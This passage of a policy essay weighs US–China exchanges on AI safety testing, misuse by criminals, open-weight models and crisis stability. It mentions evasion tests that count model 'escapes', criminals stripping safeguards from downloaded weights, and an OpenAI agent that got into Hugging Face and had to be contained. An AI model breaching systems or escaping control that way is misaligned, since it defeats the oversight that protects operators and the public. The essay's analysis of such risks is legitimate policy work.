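The US and Chinese governments should share thresholds, the general design of a test and summary results, but withhold answer keys, transcripts and methods for strengthening the model. The drawback is that a Chinese laboratory that can't repeat an American test has to take the result on trust.

The two sides could build some of that trust with a less dangerous test, in which both teams run the same evasion test on identical copies of an older model and compare scores. If one team recorded four times as many escapes as the other, the engineers would look for the reason. Success would show that both teams know how to test, but not that either would be honest about a more sensitive result.

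### The Chinese case for starting with criminals and terrorists

Xiao calls preventing misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and suggests beginning with cyberattacks and biology. Experts from both countries already discuss these subjects unofficially, so she thinks the main obstacles are political. She also proposes that the two countries make their methods for labeling AI-generated material compatible and cooperate against AI-enabled fraud.

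Her case has some official support. The chair's statement at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that joint work against telephone and online fraud had produced good results. Police who already exchange evidence about fraud could also warn each other about new AI techniques without waiting for a separate protocol.

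Nuclear nonproliferation is an older precedent. Guest and Williams note that both countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restrict the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, even though the two compete in those weapons. The United States has accused China of breaking these obligations, for example through nuclear exports to Pakistan.

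Warnings about software flaws would also be of practical use to China. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organizations use Mythos to strengthen their defenses, in a program that had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none was Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. They think giving China access is too contentious even to put on the agenda. Americans could still warn Chinese engineers about flaws in software that both countries use, ideally when a repair is ready, so that the warning doesn't help attackers.

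The word "misuse" is the weak point in this case. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a tool for detecting misuse could also detect political criticism. Guest and Williams advise asking what a technique would be used against before sharing it. The protocol could list particular acts, such as making a biological weapon or extorting money from a hospital, and leave out speech. Hackers who work for a government part of the time will still cause disputes. If a warning can't name them, it may still be able to describe their methods.

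### Models that anyone can download

Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, almost all Chinese models are released this way. A developer that keeps its weights private can block a suspicious customer, study the logs and repair a safeguard. Once the weights are public, a criminal can remove the safeguards on their own computer without the developer seeing it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

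Downloadable models leave a large gap in any protocol for keeping powerful models from non-state actors. If Washington restricts an American model and a downloadable one matches it nine months later, the restriction has delayed access to those capabilities by nine months. That time is valuable if defenders use it to repair software, and an exchange could warn them when a downloadable model is close to matching the restricted one.

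Beijing is unlikely to give up publishing model weights. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes it as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. China also promotes equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, and the export controls it proposed in October exempt technology that is already public. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure over open weights as an attempt to hold back its industry. American pressure would also be hypocritical, since Washington encourages its own companies to publish models.

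Downloadable models help defenders too. Xiao notes that a Chinese open-source model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face. A protocol that treated all downloadable models as threats would have classified this one as a threat.

MacCarthy and Schonander describe the security of these models as an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from joint work. The exchange could focus on what developers do before publishing a model, while they can still withhold it. They could test the model with its safeguards removed, as a criminal would use it. If it exceeded the agreed threshold for biological weapons, the developer could hold back the weights and offer the model only through its own servers. Each government would decide whether to require this.

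When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American testers can download the model, run their most sensitive tests at home and send Beijing only the result. Chinese testers can't do the same with an American model whose weights are private, and they may have no access at all to the strongest ones. To make the exchange fair, American companies would have to provide summary results for their own models. Otherwise Beijing would receive complaints about Chinese models and no comparable information about American ones.

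### Indirect routes to stability

This exchange mostly helps with dangers outside the US–China rivalry. If a warning stops a terrorist from using a model to make a pathogen, people in both countries are safer, but neither government has learned whether the other is about to attack or how fast it is building. The subject appeals to former officials and other experts partly because it lies outside the rivalry, but that also means it does little directly for crisis stability or arms-race stability.

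Exchanging test methods and warnings about misuse could help in a crisis by preventing criminals from causing an incident that one government blames on the other. If an incident does occur, an earlier warning could make it easier to believe that the rival was not responsible. Suppose a criminal gang shuts down a port during a crisis, and the victim's estimate of the probability that its rival is about to strike rises from 0.5 to 0.65, above the crisis model's threshold of 0.6. If the rival had described the gang's methods a month before, and investigators now find signs of them in the port's computers, the estimate might stay at 0.5. But a government planning an attack could send such a warning as an alibi, then copy the gang's methods. Warnings will therefore be most persuasive when the victim has its own evidence about the gang.

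The exchange could affect the arms race by changing what each side believes about the other's models. As with declarations of computing power, accurate results would calm a government that had overestimated its rival and alarm one that had underestimated it. Guest and Williams suspect that overestimates are more common, but note that ChatGPT surprised many governments. They also cite a formal model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning. Many people expect a small lead to matter that much in the race for superintelligence, which is a reason to report broad bands instead of exact scores.

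A company that believes its foreign competitors skip safety tests has an excuse to skip its own. Detailed discussions between testers could weaken that excuse. A government could still hide its worst results with little risk of discovery, but it would gain little, since the tests mainly protect its own population.

The exchange could also prepare for a stronger agreement, such as a rule that new models must pass certain tests before release. That rule can't work until both countries accept the tests, and engineers who had compared methods for two years would have settled many of the details. Inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the model a company tested was the one it released.
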